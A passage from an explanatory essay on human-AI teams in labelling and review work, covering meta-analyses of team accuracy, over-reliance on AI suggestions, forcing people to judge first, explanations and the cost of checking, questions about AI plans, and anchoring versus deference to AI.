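They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people and the AI make independent errors, and the team fails only when both are wrong or when it chooses the wrong answer of the two. To reach 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to do so in 69% of those cases. For the birds, they chose the right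 answer in about 86% of such cases and needed only 61% to match their own unaided accuracy.

The comparison with the AI comes down to two quantities, each a share of all items:

**team accuracy − AI accuracy = AI errors corrected − right AI answers overturned**

This makes an accurate AI hard to improve on. Suppose people overturn 5% of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so people must correct 45% of its errors to match the AI alone. If it is right 95% of the time, they must correct 95% of its errors.

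People may also correct an AI less when it is much better than they are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this the "dominance trap" and report it from seven clinical case studies. They also found that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone despite some automation bias, as long as the two tend to make different errors.

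The type of task mattered too. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the task was to choose among fixed options, teams of people and machines did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, teams did better on average (+0.19), but that result came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Labelling and checking are mostly choices among fixed options, so the negative figure is the relevant one here.

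The results behind these averages varied greatly between experiments. There were signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The loss of 0.23 therefore applies to that arrangement and is little evidence about others, such as giving each party the part of a task it does best. Only three experiments had divided the work in advance.

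### Pooled results for generative AI

The 2024 analysis is already old for this field. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss relative to the better of human or machine alone disappears in the studies from 2022–23, which showed no overall gain either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, so the averages may not apply to current systems.

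Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI by itself, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. So the pattern is not limited to older classifiers, although its size remains uncertain.

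Two results differ from those of the 2024 analysis. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which the earlier analysis had too few cases to establish. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in 2024 they made no significant difference. Neither result shows cause and effect, since studies that use explanations, for example, may differ in other ways. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

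AI agents did almost all the work for the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and people checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the first one's decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers it checked. This is reassuring about the numbers, but both models could have misread how an experiment worked in the same way.

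### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 crowdworkers. Shown photographs of meals, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

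Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation right away, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs that interrupt quick acceptance, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. These participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table covers the first step, finding the ingredient.

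| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Comparison with the group that had no AI shows that over-reliance caused most of the fall from 49% to 8%. Forcing people to slow down recovered nearly half of the loss but left overall accuracy unchanged, and both groups did far worse than the AI alone.

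People probably lost the rest of the gain by rejecting correct suggestions. Judging from the overall figures, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. With a gain of 19 points on wrong suggestions and a loss of 5 on right ones, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). If people reacted the same way to an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The exact threshold is unreliable because the 5-point loss is calculated from rounded averages.

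People also found the forcing designs more complex, and across all designs they handled the AI's errors best with the ones they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the forcing designs, but they were also the ones who trusted and liked them less than the ordinary designs. If a team lets its members choose, the people whom forcing would help most may therefore choose an ordinary design.

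Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs and reported their results together. This supports interrupting people in some way, but it doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. Answering first usually takes the reviewer more time.

*WhoSaidIt*, the dataset of speaker attributes, shows how a project can accept that drawback and still save work. A team at the language-learning company Duolingo had a large, unreliable collection of labelled sentences and could not afford to redo all of it. They compared a language model's labels with the old ones and sent annotators about twice as many sentences where the two disagreed as where they agreed. The annotators judged these sentences without considering the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear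 evidence against it.

The model thus selected which sentences people reviewed, without showing them its suggestions first. Models may still have influenced them indirectly, since experts had used another model's observations to write the guidelines. The project did not test whether its procedure reduced anchoring. The procedure can also miss mistakes that the old label and the model share, because those sentences are less likely to reach an annotator.

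### Explanations and the cost of checking

In early studies, people given explanations did better than people working alone, but not necessarily because the explanations helped them see when the machine was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was much better than the people in all the studies they reviewed. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it teaches them nothing about its errors. The same effect could account for the larger gains from explanations in the 2026 meta-analysis.

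Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowdworkers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for reviews and a short argument for logic questions.

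On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when only the confidence score was shown and 88% when highlights were added. Teams also beat both people alone and the AI alone on the other two tasks, and explanations again brought no significant improvement. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong.

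The five-point gain over the AI may be hard to reproduce, because ordinary annotation teams seldom get the feedback or bonuses these participants had. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned 5 cents for every right answer and an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

The researchers also tried presenting arguments for two answers whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their accuracy did not improve. This applied to 25 items in each set of reviews. The AI was right on 18 of them, so making people doubt them all put 18 right answers at risk to catch 7 wrong ones.

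The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes but not in smaller ones, look at first like a contradiction. The cost of checking explains much of the difference. A person has reason to check a suggestion if the effort is smaller than the expected benefit:

**benefit of checking = chance the suggestion is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error**

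If a machine is right 90% of the time, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each missed error wastes ten minutes, then checking saves an average of 48 seconds (0.1 × 0.8 × 10 minutes). Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes twenty seconds, but not if it takes three minutes. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking fast enough to be worthwhile, as a drawn path does in a large maze and a quotation can do in a court file.

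Highlighting words in a beer review saves people almost no effort, because they can read the whole review in a few seconds and need to read it anyway to know whether the highlights are fair. An argument for a wrong answer to a logic question may even add work, since the reader has to find the flaw in the argument as well as solve the problem.

The formula also implies a limit to this remedy. As the machine makes fewer errors, checking its suggestions brings less benefit. A check that is worth 48 seconds at 90% accuracy is worth only about 5 seconds at 99%, so people may not read even a well-designed explanation.

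### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems that write longer documents often show a plan first, and checking a plan is harder than checking a label. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan make people more critical. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones), which also appeared in the draft.

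After looking at the plan and draft, participants answered "assumptions" questions, "what-if" questions, both or neither. An assumptions question asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan and offered possible answers to choose from. A what-if question asked participants to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.

People who answered assumptions questions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The experiment therefore shows that assumptions questions worked better than what-if questions, but not that they "most effectively reduced overreliance," as the abstract states. Nobody did the writing tasks without AI, so the experiment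 measured undercorrection.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, puts the assumptions group last in accuracy and the what-if group first. This is the opposite of the simple averages, although the paper describes the two as consistent. The second analysis also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, again the reverse of the averages. A likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, assumptions questions did beat no questions, but readers can't be sure without the data.

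The two kinds of question called for different thinking, but they also differed in how they were written. A language model wrote the assumptions questions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The possible answers may have pointed people toward the faulty step. Uneven dropout could also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but 45 people finished in the assumptions group and 60 in the group without questions.

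The questions seem to have only modest drawbacks. Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who answered questions were no more likely to reject a sound plan. They rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce the errors they accepted. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the assumptions questions "more annoying than helpful" and another said the what-if questions interrupted their thinking. Such questions might bother a reviewer who sees them fifty times a day more than someone who sees them five times in an hour.

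### Anchored, or deferring to a better source?

Each of these remedies assumes a reason why people accept wrong suggestions. People may anchor on the suggestion and adjust too little, or they may defer to the machine because they believe it is more accurate than they are.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers too readily describe following AI advice as anchoring bias. Collins criticizes a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, *Deciding fast and slow*, in which crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that confirmed it. In the first experiment's main task, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, so it was right only 58% of the time. Workers who had more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more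 often, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as a sign of reduced anchoring.

Collins objects that people who believe what they have been told, and have seen it confirmed, are not biased when they act on it. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a student will pass, and an AI with independent evidence predicts that the student will fail. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance of failure is about 79%, and the worker should switch. If it is 58% accurate, the chance is only about 48%, and the worker should not switch. A worker who switches after being told that the AI is 85% accurate, when it is actually 58% accurate, has reasoned correctly from false information.

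Collins also points out that disagreement with the AI fits both explanations. Extra time might let people move further from an anchor, or let them find a good reason to overrule a source they otherwise trust. In a second experiment, the arrangements that made workers follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks that where the AI is better than people, as it often is, people usually err by moving too far from its answer.

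The criticism is right about what that experiment can show, but the harm remains, because a wrong label is still wrong even if someone had good reasons to accept it. Deference to the AI doesn't explain everything either. The crowdworkers who labelled New Yorkers' conversations followed suggestions about as often whether or not the screen credited the suggestions to AI. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, the wording of a warning mattered even when the stated error rate was the same, which rational trust in the AI can't explain. But crowdworkers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong emissions figures, as one would expect if trust in the source matters. Both processes probably operate, in proportions that vary with the task.

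The answer affects which remedy should work.

| Remedy | If people are anchored | If people defer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Should help, because they start from their own answer | Should help little, because they will still switch to the source they trust more |
| Accurate information about the machine's reliability | Should help little | Should help, because it corrects the reason for deferring |
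| Evidence that is cheap to check | May help them move further | Should help, because it gives them grounds to overrule the machine |

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs helped, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions. Many may have thought the AI knew more about carbohydrates than they did.

Giving people a single figure for a machine's reliability can reduce deference, but if it lowers their trust in every suggestion, they will also reject more right ones, which is the trade-off Collins describes. Confidence scores for each item can avoid this if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the separation was better, more people beat both the AI and their own first answers. When the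 chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose by 10 percentage points, the team's result rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

That remedy takes the reviewer almost no time, but whether it works depends on the machine. GPT-5-mini's confidence scores, for example, would not have helped people identify which of its verdicts on the deception transcripts to doubt.
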